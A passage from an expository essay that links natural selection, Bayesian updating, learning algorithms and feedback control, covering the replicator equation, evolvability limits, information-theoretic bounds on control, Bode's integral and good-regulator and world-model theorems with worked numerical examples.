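The figures 0.75 and 0.25 are likelihoods, the probabilities that each hypothesis gives to what happened. Now suppose variant A makes up 20% of a very large asexual population and leaves three offspring, while variant B leaves one. In the next generation, A's share is

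(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.43

The general formula is the replicator equation, xᵢ′ = xᵢwᵢ/w̄, where xᵢ is a variant's share of the population, wᵢ is its fitness and w̄ is the mean fitness. It has the same form as Bayes's rule, with shares as probabilities and fitness as likelihood. A fitness of 3 can't be a probability, but *Redefining Fitness* (2025) points out that dividing every variant's fitness by the same number, such as 4, doesn't change the resulting shares. The population can follow this rule without any of its members learning anything. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) contrasts this with models in which the players themselves reason by Bayes's rule and selection acts on them in the usual way.

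*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) independently reported the match between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation. The second paper treats Bayesian updating as an especially simple case of the replicator equation. Fitness can depend on how common each variant is, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but a coin's chance of landing heads doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) also calls the replicator equation more general for this reason.

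Mutation limits the match further. Bayes's rule can't raise a hypothesis's probability from zero, just as selection alone can't produce a variant that nobody carries, but mutation can produce one. If 10% of each variant's offspring mutate into the other, A's share in the example ends at 44% instead of 43%. A statistician would get the same figure by allowing a 10% chance that someone secretly swaps the coins after each toss. But the statistician allows for swaps because they may happen, whereas mutations continue even if the environment stays the same.

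Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, therefore proposes a different analogy. Each mutation is a natural experiment, with the parent as the control. The change in mean fitness is then

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(wτ)/w̄

where τ is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of a type's offspring. This is Price's equation with fitness as the trait, and it gives the transmission term a causal meaning for asexual populations in a constant environment. A biologist could estimate τ by comparing parents with their mutant offspring. Selection itself makes a different comparison, because a variant spreads if it beats the population average, whether or not it beats its parent. If the average is 2, a mutation that raises fitness from 1 to 1.5 still loses ground, and one that lowers it from 4 to 3 gains.

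### Genes as players in a game

The multiplicative weights algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options. It keeps a weight for each option, multiplies the weight by 1 + ε × payoff after every round, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its average payoff ends up almost as high as that of the best single option in hindsight, and the shortfall is called regret. According to *Making the most of potential*, the update becomes exactly the replicator equation as ε grows without limit, so an asexual population behaves like a single player.

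Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, extended the match to sexual populations. In their game, each gene is a player, its versions are the options, and all the genes receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness. A version's payoff is its average fitness across the genetic partners it meets. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, give an example with two genes, where 40% of the population carries version b₁ of the second gene and 60% carries b₂:

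| Version of first gene | Share now | Fitness with b₁ | Fitness with b₂ | Average fitness | Next share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 17% |
| a₂ | 25% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 33% |
| a₃ | 50% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% |

Each share grows or shrinks by the ratio of the version's average fitness to the population's, which is 1.005.

Chastain and colleagues assumed an infinite population, no mutation and fitness differences close to zero. They also assumed that versions of different genes stay independent of each other. Meir and Parkes showed that selection generally breaks this independence. In their example, 9.4% of the next generation carries both a₁ and b₁, but independence would give 8.8%. They proved a version of the match for selection of any strength, as long as the payoffs reflect the combinations actually present in the population. The algorithm doesn't determine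 those combinations, so they have to be taken from the population again at every step.

The match does not guarantee that a population reaches the highest possible fitness. Suppose the combination AB has a fitness of 1.02, ab has 1.01, and the two mixed combinations have 1.00. In a population made up entirely of ab, neither gene could gain by switching alone, so no further regret accumulates, even though AB would be better. Meir and Parkes conclude that the population may settle at the worst local maximum, and most of their simulated populations missed the best combination. The later paper *Algorithms, games, and evolution* (2014) emphasizes that the algorithm trades off performance against entropy, which might help explain genetic diversity. Meir and Parkes reply that under weak selection the population ends up with only one version of each gene, which means zero entropy.

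Edhan and Hellman (2025), in *Game changing mutation*, also object that the original argument doesn't show that fitness rises steadily. They prove that it rises steadily to a local maximum in a continuous-time model, but they assume independent genes, which excludes the losses from recombination in Moran's model. In their account, a new mutation adds an option to the game. For example, a new version of the first gene that works better with b could move the population away from ab.

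### Force, metric, bias and noise

Frank's law, in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, covers many more kinds of update:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the parameters, which may be an organism's traits or the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, and the metric M rescales it in each direction. The bias b covers other systematic changes, and ξ is noise that averages to zero.

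The first term is the covariance in Price's equation, written as the slope of the best-fitting line times the variance: Cov(w, θ) = f × Var(θ). The two are equal because least squares leaves the line's errors uncorrelated with θ. With several traits, f becomes a list of slopes and M a table of variances and covariances. The transmission term becomes b, and Frank adds ξ. As the population narrows to a single point, the slope becomes the gradient there. M no longer has to be a variance, and a programmer can choose it. This freedom allows the law to cover so many algorithms:

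| Update | Force | Metric | Bias or noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder's equation | Slope of relative fitness | Inherited variance | None |
| Newton's method | Gradient | Inverse of the curvature | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient | Step size | Noise from using a random batch of data |
| Adam, a common method for training neural networks | Gradient | Step size divided by the typical size of recent gradients | Momentum from past gradients, plus batch noise |

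If relative fitness falls by 0.1 per unit of a trait whose inherited variance is 4, the population mean moves by −0.4. The other rows use the function x² − 6x + 10 again, starting at 11, where the slope is 16 and the curvature is 2. Newton's method moves down by 16/2 = 8 and lands on the minimum at 3. Gradient descent with a step size of ¼ moves down by 4. If a batch of data gave a slope of 18 by chance, stochastic gradient descent with the same step size would move down by 4.5. Adam would take steps of about the same length whether the slope stayed at 16 or at 0.16.

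Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change", which seems the right way to read it. Newton's method is fast because its metric is the inverse of the curvature, but the law doesn't require a population's variance to equal that inverse. A population with no inherited variance can't move at all, however steep the slope. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) suggests that inherited variation might be tied to the curvature of fitness, much as some learning algorithms tie their metric to the noise in the gradient. This would be a substantive claim about organisms, but the paper offers it only as a possible relation.

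Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the law is "taxonomic rather than generative" because it can label an algorithm's parts without showing whether any evolving population would behave that way. Grimmer divides a large asexual population into lineages. Mutation adds a fixed amount of variance in each generation, and any of it that doesn't increase the variance within lineages must appear as random movement of their means. If mutation adds 1 and the variance within a lineage rises from 4 to 4.6, about 0.4 appears as random movement. With noise of this size, stochastic gradient descent and several variants of Newton's method become faithful simulations of evolution, though Adam also needs a small change to its momentum. Ordinary training noise comes from the choice of data, and there is no particular reason for it to be this size, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary training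 is an evolutionary process.

### Differences that the shared formula hides

| | Natural selection | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The shares of many variants | One list of parameters |
| Evidence used | Who survives and reproduces | Computed slopes |
| Source of change | Mutations that are blind to their effects | Steps along the slope |
| Objective | Often shifts as the population changes | Usually fixed by the developers |
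| What carries over | Genes, without what the individual learned | The updated parameters |

Frank's terms are enough to calculate how a population's mean trait value changes, but they don't describe its individual members. If half the members have a trait value of 0 and half have 6, the mean is 3, but no member has that value. Such a population can explore two peaks at once, whereas gradient descent starting at 3 can move toward only one of them.

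*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classifies stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection on parameters, but acknowledges the objection that the gradient biases the variation. Blind variation can still lead in the same direction as the gradient on average. Grimmer describes a 2021 result by Whitelam and colleagues that randomly mutating a network's parameters and accepting or rejecting each mutation by score approximates gradient descent with noise. The larger difference is in the amount of computation. Measuring the slope for a million parameters by changing them one at a time takes a million and one trials. Backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks, computes all the slopes with a few times the computation of one trial.

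Learning and natural selection differ only in degree in how much their objectives change over time. A program that learns a game by playing against itself faces stronger opponents as it improves, and selection for some traits, such as resistance to cold, may stay much the same for many generations.

Inheritance separates learning from natural selection more sharply. Frank describes a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in which one string of 20 binary digits succeeds and all others fail equally. Individuals try variations of their inherited string during their lives but pass on the original. Suppose each makes 100 tries, and every try flips each inherited digit with a probability of 1 in 10. Someone born with three wrong digits finds the answer 1.7% of the time, compared with 14% for two wrong digits and 74% for one. Learning therefore lets selection favour strings that are closer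 to the answer, even though nobody inherits what was learned.

Frank describes this as making an unsolvable search easy. That overstates the benefit if tries within a lifetime count as queries, because the no free lunch theorem still applies to finding the needle for the first time. After that, learning helps by rewarding inherited strings that are close to the needle but don't match it. In ordinary network training, by contrast, every learned change carries over directly to the next step.

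### What selection can learn in a feasible time

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, used the link with learning to prove limits on selection. In Valiant's model, an organism gives a single yes-or-no response to a combination of n conditions, each of which holds or doesn't, and an ideal function gives the best response to every combination. Performance is the average agreement with that function. In each generation, mutation supplies a limited number of variants, and a limited number of experiences gives a rough estimate of how well each performs. Selection keeps a clear improvement if there is one, and otherwise a variant that does about as well as the current organism. A class of functions is evolvable if this process can closely approach any ideal function in the class while the population, the number of experiences and the number of generations grow no faster than a fixed power of n and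 of the required accuracy.

Suppose an organism should ideally respond only when conditions 1, 4 and 7 all hold, and all combinations of conditions are equally likely. An organism that always responds is right 12.5% of the time. Requiring condition 1 raises this to 62.5%, adding condition 4 raises it to 87.5%, and adding condition 7 makes it 100%. Valiant proved that rules of this kind are evolvable. *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism* (Diochnos, 2021) extended the result to independent conditions that each hold with the same probability of at most one third.

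Now suppose the organism should respond when an odd number of the conditions in a particular subset hold. Any two different parity rules of this kind agree in exactly half of all cases, so a rule that leaves out one relevant condition does no better than chance. With 20 conditions, only one of the 2²⁰ possible subsets does better, so selection again has no partial success to build on. Valiant proved that parity rules are not evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely. A learner who sees the correct response in each case can find the rule easily, because each case gives an equation for which conditions count. With 20 conditions, thirty random cases are almost always enough.

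In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, Feldman (2010) shows that, under Valiant's measure of performance, selection can learn exactly those classes of functions that a learner could learn from slightly inaccurate estimates of how strongly the target correlates with functions the learner chooses. If responses can be graded and performance depends on squared error, the learner can also use estimates of other averages. Selection can't learn parity under either measure. Gradient descent has the same limit when it receives only an approximate gradient of the average error, because that gradient is also an average over cases. The argument doesn't apply to training on individual examples, because each example can include its own correct answer.

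*Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the same classes remain evolvable when the ideal function changes slowly, so the boundary doesn't depend on a fixed environment. The model is still far from biology, and Fidalgo and Ye (2025), who simulated it with a genetic algorithm, describe it as largely untested. It also leaves out learning within a lifetime, since an organism's response depends only on current conditions. An animal that remembered thirty cases and their outcomes could work out a parity rule that selection could never have built directly into its genes.

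## Steering by feedback and the information it needs

An animal that acts on what it remembers is a controller, and control theory is about how well a controller can do with the measurements it has. For example, the weather might randomly move a room's temperature up or down by about 1 degree each hour, with each change lasting until something reverses it. A heating and cooling unit on a timer runs open loop, meaning it doesn't measure the temperature, so the changes accumulate and the room is typically off by 10 degrees after 100 hours. With a thermostat that closes the loop by measuring the error and cancelling it every hour, the room is typically off by 1 degree, however long the thermostat runs.

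The timer can still handle anything its owner can predict, such as cold nights, but unpredictable weather requires feedback.

### Weighing errors against effort

Cancelling the whole error every hour may waste energy. Optimal control balances error against energy use by adding up a cost over time and finding the rule that minimizes the expected total. Suppose the cost for each hour is x² + u², where x is the error in degrees and u is the number of degrees by which the unit changes the temperature.

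In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman found a way to solve such problems without comparing whole sequences of actions. By Bellman's principle, the best policy from any state is the best first step followed by the best policy from wherever that step leads. If V(x) is the lowest expected cost from state x onwards, then

V(x) = min over u of [cost of x and u now + expected V(next state)]

One can therefore work backwards from the end. With no action left, the penalty for an error of x is x². With one action left, the unit should correct half the error, because u² + (x + u)² is smallest at u = −x/2. The total penalty, including x² for the current error, is then 1.5x², and the calculation for the hour before uses only this total.

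| Actions left | Share of the error to correct | Cost from here on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | x² |
| 1 | 50% | 1.5x² |
| 2 | 60% | 1.6x² |
| 3 | 61.5% | 1.615x² |
| Very many | 61.8% | 1.618x² |

Random weather adds a fixed amount to the expected cost but doesn't change the best correction.

The method needs much more computation when the state has many parts. If each temperature can take 100 values, a table for one temperature has 100 entries and a table for six has a trillion. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) describes the exact method as practically intractable when the controller can measure only part of the state, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables and time steps.

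### Reading a goal off a controller

In 1964, Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of whether a given linear controller, one whose action is a fixed multiple of the measured state, is optimal for some quadratic cost.

The room gives a simple version of the question. Let the thermostat correct a share k of the error every hour, and let the cost be qx² + ru², with q and r positive. Any k between 0 and 2 brings the error down in the long run. But working through Bellman's equation shows that only values between 0 and 1 are optimal for some cost, and that they reveal the weights:

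q/r = k²/(1 − k)

Correcting 61.8% of the error at each step is optimal for a thermostat if error and effort count equally, and correcting 90% is optimal if error counts 8.1 times as much as effort. A thermostat that corrects 150% turns an error of 4 degrees into −2, then 1, and eventually settles at the set point. No weighting of error and effort makes this optimal, because correcting exactly 100% would take less effort and leave no error.

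Behaviour can therefore be evidence against a proposed kind of goal, even though every behaviour maximizes something. But this depends on which costs are allowed. The cost (u + 1.5x)² is also quadratic, and it is zero exactly when the thermostat corrects 150% of the error. If costs that mix u and x in this way are allowed, every linear controller is optimal for one of them, so a linear controller's behaviour can't rule out a quadratic cost.

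Even within the narrower family, the inference has two weaknesses. If the controller responds to two measurements, such as air and wall temperature, its behaviour gives the observer only two numbers, but the cost has three weights besides the one on effort, so a range of costs may fit perfectly. The observer also has to know what the controller's designer believed about the room. If the designer thought the unit was half as powerful as it is, the same 61.8% would imply a weight of 0.55 on errors instead of 1.

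An inferred cost lets us make a prediction that we couldn't make from a description of the behaviour alone. If someone replaces the unit with one that has half the power, a controller that still minimizes x² + u² should raise its setting from 0.62 to 0.78 per degree of error. *Discovering Agents* points out that an ordinary thermostat wouldn't adapt.

### Enough responses for the disturbances

A controller with too few possible actions can't do well, however it chooses among them. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, stated this as the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. Suppose the weather cools a room by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, and a heater can either stay off or add 2 degrees. The table gives the resulting error.

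| Cooling | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |

The best policy is to switch the heater on when the weather cools the room by 2 or 3 degrees, which leaves an error of 0 or −1. No policy can produce the same result in all four cases. The entries in each column all differ, so each setting produces any given temperature in at most one kind of weather. Two settings can produce it in at most two, so the four kinds of weather must lead to at least two temperatures. By the same reasoning, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. In bits, the variety of outcomes is at least log₂ D − log₂ R, which here is 2 − 1 = 1.

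The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. Thick insulation breaks this assumption because it can keep the room at one temperature in all four kinds of weather without responding to any of them. The law also counts only the available responses. A heater with four settings could hold the temperature exactly, but only if it received a signal indicating which setting to use.

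### A bit of order for a bit of information

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved in 2000 how much that information can be worth. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's choice of action. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here H is entropy, ΔH_open is the most entropy that open-loop control could remove, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between system and controller. Each bit the controller gathers about the system lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without measurement.

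Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, which gives it 1 bit of entropy, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller cannot reduce the entropy, because a random switch is still random after being flipped. A perfect sensor supplies 1 bit of information. The controller can then flip the switch whenever it is on, so the switch always ends up off and the entropy falls to zero. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up on 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the entropy removed again equals the information supplied. A controller that could also force the switch off would need no sensor.

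Touchette and Lloyd prove this limit in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. After a reading, the controller applies one action to all the states that the reading leaves possible, just as an open-loop controller would. On average, the remaining uncertainty H(X|C) therefore falls by at most ΔH_open. An observer who hasn't seen the reading is at least as uncertain about the result as one who has. The total reduction from H(X) is therefore at most ΔH_open plus H(X) − H(X|C), which is the mutual information.

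The proof requires ΔH_open to be the largest reduction possible without feedback from any starting distribution, because each sensor reading changes the distribution the controller acts on. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups. One action moves it to cup 1 if it is in cup 2 and otherwise does nothing. Another first swaps cup 1 with cup 3 and cup 2 with cup 4, then does the same. Without a sensor, either action removes half a bit of entropy. A sensor that tells whether the marble is in the first two cups or the last two provides 1 bit of information, and with it the controller can always get the marble into cup 1, removing 2 bits. That is more than the sensor's 1 bit plus the half bit removed without it. But ΔH_open is 1 bit, because the first action removes that much when the marble is equally likely to be in cup 1 or cup 2, so the theorem's limit is 2 bits.

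Controllers often fall short of the limit. If the switch is initially on only 5% of the time, acting on the sensor that is wrong 10% of the time raises the entropy from 0.29 bits to 0.47, so the controller should ignore it. A thermostat can also respond too strongly to its thermometer. Suppose the room's temperature error and the thermometer's noise are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 degrees and 1 degree. Cancelling the whole measured error leaves a variance of 1 and removes 1 bit of entropy. But the reading contains 1.16 bits of information about the temperature, and a thermostat that cancels only 80% of the measured error removes all 1.16 bits, leaving a variance of 0.8.

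### When the disturbances keep coming

The theorem covers a single action. Adding up the information from many readings can overstate what a controller has learned, because reading an unchanged switch twice with a perfect sensor gives only 1 bit in total. Cao and Feito (2012) explain in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that only the part of each reading that earlier actions don't already reflect can reduce the entropy further.

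A controller may need a steady supply of information just to keep its error from growing. Under the data rate theorem, stabilizing an unstable linear system whose error doubles every second takes more than 1 bit per second. Touchette and Lloyd tested a similar limit on a chaotic equation, x′ = rx(1 − x). They simulated about 10,000 runs in which a controller made slight adjustments to r to hold x near an unstable point. At one such point, uncertainty about x grew by a factor of 1.5 per step, so the controller needed about 0.59 bits per step just to offset that growth. To keep x within a given interval, its sensor had to locate x to within two-thirds of that interval's width. In the simulations, controllers whose sensors rounded their readings came close to the best performance the limit allows, while those with normally distributed sensor noise did much worse.

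The data rate theorem doesn't cover how much information it takes to control a system more precisely, or to control one that is already stable. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound for both cases. To hold a system in a steady distribution of states, a controller needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the controller were turned off. This is because in a steady state, control has to remove entropy as fast as disturbances add it, and it can only do so with information about the state.

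For a switch that vibration flips once a minute on average, the rule gives these minimum rates:

| Share of time the switch is off | Bits per minute |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 6.5 |

The controller that needs the least information to manage this switch sometimes turns it on by mistake. A controller that acted only when the switch was in the wrong position would need more. Leighton and colleagues show that the best policy reproduces the vibration's effects backwards in time. Vibration usually moves a correct switch to the wrong position, but it occasionally corrects a wrong one, and the controller makes an error when it reproduces that correction in reverse. Such policies are exactly optimal when the disturbances don't depend on the state, and in simulations of other cases they were often close to optimal.

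The same calculation applies to bacteria that swim towards food. *E. coli* swims straight for a while and then tumbles into a new direction, and it climbs the gradient much more slowly than the limit allows for the information it uses. But the limit is for a swimmer that knows its full heading, and bacteria can sense little more than whether conditions are improving. Leighton and colleagues prove that when a swimmer can sense only this, and has very little information, the best strategy is to reverse direction at a rate that depends on that signal. Some bacteria, including the one that causes cholera, do reverse, so it is plausible that they evolved an optimal strategy, but the model leaves out other factors that might favour reversing.

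### Narrow outcomes and good ones

Entropy measures only how concentrated the outcomes are. If the switch's sensor is always wrong, the controller still gets 1 bit from it and removes 1 bit, but the switch always ends up on instead of off. This controller is perfect by the theorem's standard. A thermostat that holds a bedroom at 40 degrees removes as much entropy as one that holds it at 20. Entropy also ignores how far apart the outcomes are. A room that is always at either 20 or 40 degrees has less entropy than one that spends equal time at 19, 20, 21 and 22.

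In their first paper, Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires the ability to limit entropy, though it also takes more than that. But a controller needs this ability only when the aim is precision. Suppose each of 20 switches is on with a probability of one quarter, and a controller without sensors flips them all. The expected number of switches that are on rises from 5 to 15, while the entropy stays the same. Measured against the original probabilities, a result of 15 counts as 18 bits of optimization power. The theorem therefore doesn't limit optimization power, and a controller can achieve a lot of it without measuring anything if its designer knew which way to push. A controller may also need no information when the aim is to spread the states out, as in mixing paint.

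One remedy is to specify the whole distribution of desired outcomes and measure the KL divergence between it and the distribution the controller achieves. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, tried a version of this on a simulated channel of turbulent fluid. Jets in the walls pushed against the motion that sensors detected a short distance away, and the target distribution specified lower drag as well as less variation in it. Their method chose the height of the sensors and the strength of the jets, and reduced drag by about 26%. These settings matched those other researchers had found by trying many combinations, so the gain came from a known technique.

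Another remedy is to return to costs. Bania proves that a feedback controller's saving over the best open-loop controller is at most some function of the mutual information, and that this function is zero when the information is zero. This general result is close to a definition, since the function is the largest saving that any strategy makes with that much information. Under further assumptions, the saving is at most a constant times the information, but the constant depends entirely on the stakes. A test that shows a doctor which of two drugs will cure a patient and which will kill them yields 1 bit, as does one that shows which of two equivalent drugs is cheaper.

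More definite answers are possible for particular cost functions. When the cost is squared error, as in the thermometer example, each bit can at best cut its expected value to a quarter. The 1.16 bits in the reading reduce it from 4 to 0.8, which matches this limit. For linear systems that run indefinitely, *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control. Part I* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016) derives a lower bound on the information rate needed to achieve a given quadratic cost. Cao and Feito describe limits for a device that switches a force on and off to push jittering particles in one direction. The extra speed from feedback grows at most with the square root of the information per step, while the extra power grows at most in proportion to it. How much a given amount of information can improve performance therefore depends on how performance is measured, and must be calculated separately for each measure.

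### Pushing down one frequency raises another

More information doesn't remove every limit on feedback. Because a loop takes time to respond, its correction for a fast disturbance may arrive when the disturbance has already reversed, and then it makes matters worse. In the 1940s, the engineer Hendrik Bode found that this harm follows a strict budget. Let S(ω) be the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without, for a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. A value of 0.1 means that feedback removes nine-tenths of the error, and a value above 1 means that feedback amplifies it. Bode's integral states that

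∫ ln S(ω) dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the system's unstable motions)

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. For a system that is stable without control, the right-hand side is zero, so any suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. For an unstable system, amplification has to outweigh suppression. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) sums this up as "there is no free lunch", although the result has no connection with the theorem about search algorithms.

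The formula holds for linear systems that don't change over time and have one measured and one controlled signal. The closed loop must be stable, and its response to high frequencies must fall off faster than 1/ω. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) describes how later researchers used information theory to extend the formula to nonlinear systems and noisy communication channels.

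By itself, the integral isn't very restrictive, because a controller could spread the amplification so thinly over an enormous range of frequencies that nobody would notice. Real hardware rules this out, since motors and sensors stop responding properly above some frequency. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, revisits a calculation by the engineer Gunter Stein for the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Without control, an error in its pitch would double about every 0.12 seconds, a growth rate of 6 per second. Stein assumed good suppression up to a frequency of 3 radians per second and usable hardware up to 40. The lowest possible peak in S is then

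exp[(6π + 3)/40] = 1.73

A stable aircraft with the same hardware and demands would have a peak of only 1.08. The peak would have had to be at most 1.31 to guarantee the margin for delays that military rules required. According to Stein, the design teams argued for years about what one team or another was doing wrong, even though this short calculation would have shown that the aircraft was going to be marginal.

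Grauer finds that Stein was partly mistaken about the source of the figure of 40, since the airframe's own vibrations began nearer 70. Putting 70 into the formula still gives a peak of 1.37. In detailed models of the X-29, the peak was 1.3 in slow flight, where the growth rate was about 1.5 per second, and between 2.0 and 2.7 where the growth rate was about 5 per second.

For systems that run continuously, Kalman showed that a stabilizing controller is optimal for some quadratic cost without mixed terms exactly when it amplifies disturbances at no frequency. But every loop that meets the conditions of Bode's integral amplifies disturbances at some frequency. The controllers in Kalman's problem don't meet those conditions, because they measure every part of the system's state without delay, which makes the loop's response fall off too slowly as frequency rises. A real thermostat has lags that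 it doesn't measure, such as a slow thermometer, so it can fail Kalman's test even if no controller with the same sensor could do better. An observer who ignores those lags may wrongly conclude that the thermostat has no sensible goal.

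## What internal structure good performance requires

Limits on information leave open a good controller's internal structure. An engineer can build a thermostat around a computer simulation of the house, or around a strip of metal that bends as it warms. But Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. They inferred that the brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

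### The good regulator theorem

In the theorem, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome, and the best regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. If such a regulator sometimes responded to the same state in ways that led to different outcomes, it could instead always choose the response whose outcome is more common overall. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator couldn't have been the best. Therefore, if a best regulator responds to the same state in different ways, those responses must all lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by keeping only one of them. The simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way.

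The proof establishes no more than that. For the heater that can only add 2 degrees, the best rule was to switch on when the weather cools the room by 2 or 3 degrees. This rule counts as a "model" of the weather because each kind of weather determines a setting. But leaving the heater off forever also counts as a model if the room is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference. Conant and Ashby noted that a needlessly complex regulator can be just as successful without being a model.

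In the 2021 essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. A regulator that receives only partial data and maximizes expected utility can base its response on the probability of each state given that data. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also drops the assumption that the state and response determine the outcome exactly. Neither change shows that the regulator computes probabilities internally, because a lookup table with a response for every possible input would perform equally well.

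### The internal model principle

"Model" has a stronger meaning in the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published for linear systems in 1976. To cancel a persistent disturbance fully, a controller must be able to generate the same pattern over time. Suppose an open window cools a room by an extra degree every hour. A thermostat that corrects 61.8% of the error each hour will leave the room about 1.6 degrees too cold, because it heats only while there is an error. To remove the error, the thermostat needs a stored number that grows while the room is too cold and stays constant once the error is zero, so that heating continues at a constant rate to match the heat loss. Similarly, fully cancelling a disturbance that rises and falls every 24 hours requires a 24-hour oscillation inside the controller.

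Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a more general version:

- the disturbances come from a process that runs by itself;
- from any starting point, the controller eventually brings the system to a target state and keeps it there;
- once there, the controller's internal state evolves without further input;
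- once the system has settled, the state of the disturbing process determines the state of everything else.

Under these assumptions, the controller's states follow those of the disturbing process step by step, though perhaps in less detail. Baltieri and colleagues find the last assumption hard to motivate. The assumption before it fails whenever noise keeps disturbing the system, because the controller then has to keep reacting. The principle therefore doesn't cover a thermostat in random weather.

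### Beliefs that an observer can assign

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) avoids these assumptions by changing what it means to have a model. It considers deterministic systems that change in steps. A regulator succeeds if it and its environment, once in some set of acceptable joint states, never leave that set. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

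Suppose a room warms by 1 degree a minute with the heater on and cools by 1 degree a minute with it off. The thermostat senses only whether the room has reached 19 or 21 degrees, and switches on at 19 and off at 21. While it is on, the room is at 19 or 20 at the start of each minute, so an observer can read "on" as the belief "19 or 20". After a minute of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the sensor signals 21, the thermostat switches off, and "off" means "20 or 21". If the sensor gives no signal, the room must be at 20, and the thermostat stays on. The belief "19 or 20" is still true but less precise than it could be, and the theorem allows this loss of information.

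Virgo and colleagues prove that a regulator succeeds exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that update consistently in this way and always imply that its goal is satisfied. The result holds for every successful regulator, including a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one belief that never changes. They accept that such models are trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, who learns from every clue. The observer also chooses the system's boundary, its goal and the set of joint states, so an engineer can't use the theorem to predict the system's internal structure.

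### Selection theorems

In 2021, Wentworth proposed a search for selection theorems, his term for results about the internal structure that any system must have if it performs well enough on a class of tasks. One model for such results comes from gambling. Someone who can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time maximizes expected wealth by staking everything on heads each time, but will almost certainly go broke. Staking 20% of their wealth each time maximizes its expected logarithm and gives the fastest long-run growth. Gamblers who bet this way will eventually hold nearly all the money, whatever their reasons.

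Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem applies this thinking to memory. Suppose a regulator sees a morning forecast of a 60%, 70% or 90% chance of rain and has to store a note about it until evening, when it learns which decision it faces. If the only possible decision is whether to bet on rain at even odds, it should always bet, so it needs no note. If it might also be offered a bet worth taking only above 65%, or one worth taking only above 80%, the note must distinguish all three forecasts.

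In general, the note must encode exactly the probabilities of the system's states given the early data if the regulator's decisions are optimal, the note is as short as possible, and any two different sets of probabilities require different actions in at least one later task. This result does constrain internal structure, but trained networks make mistakes and usually have memory to spare, so they don't meet the conditions exactly.

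### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces optimality with a measured degree of competence. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and the transition probabilities never change. Each goal is a sequence of at most n sub-goals, or a set of such sequences of which the agent must complete one. The agent's regret is at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

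In the proof, the agent has to bet on how its environment will behave. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7 on each push. The robot achieves its goal if it presses a left button and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it presses a right button and the door then opens more than k times.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
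|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than k |
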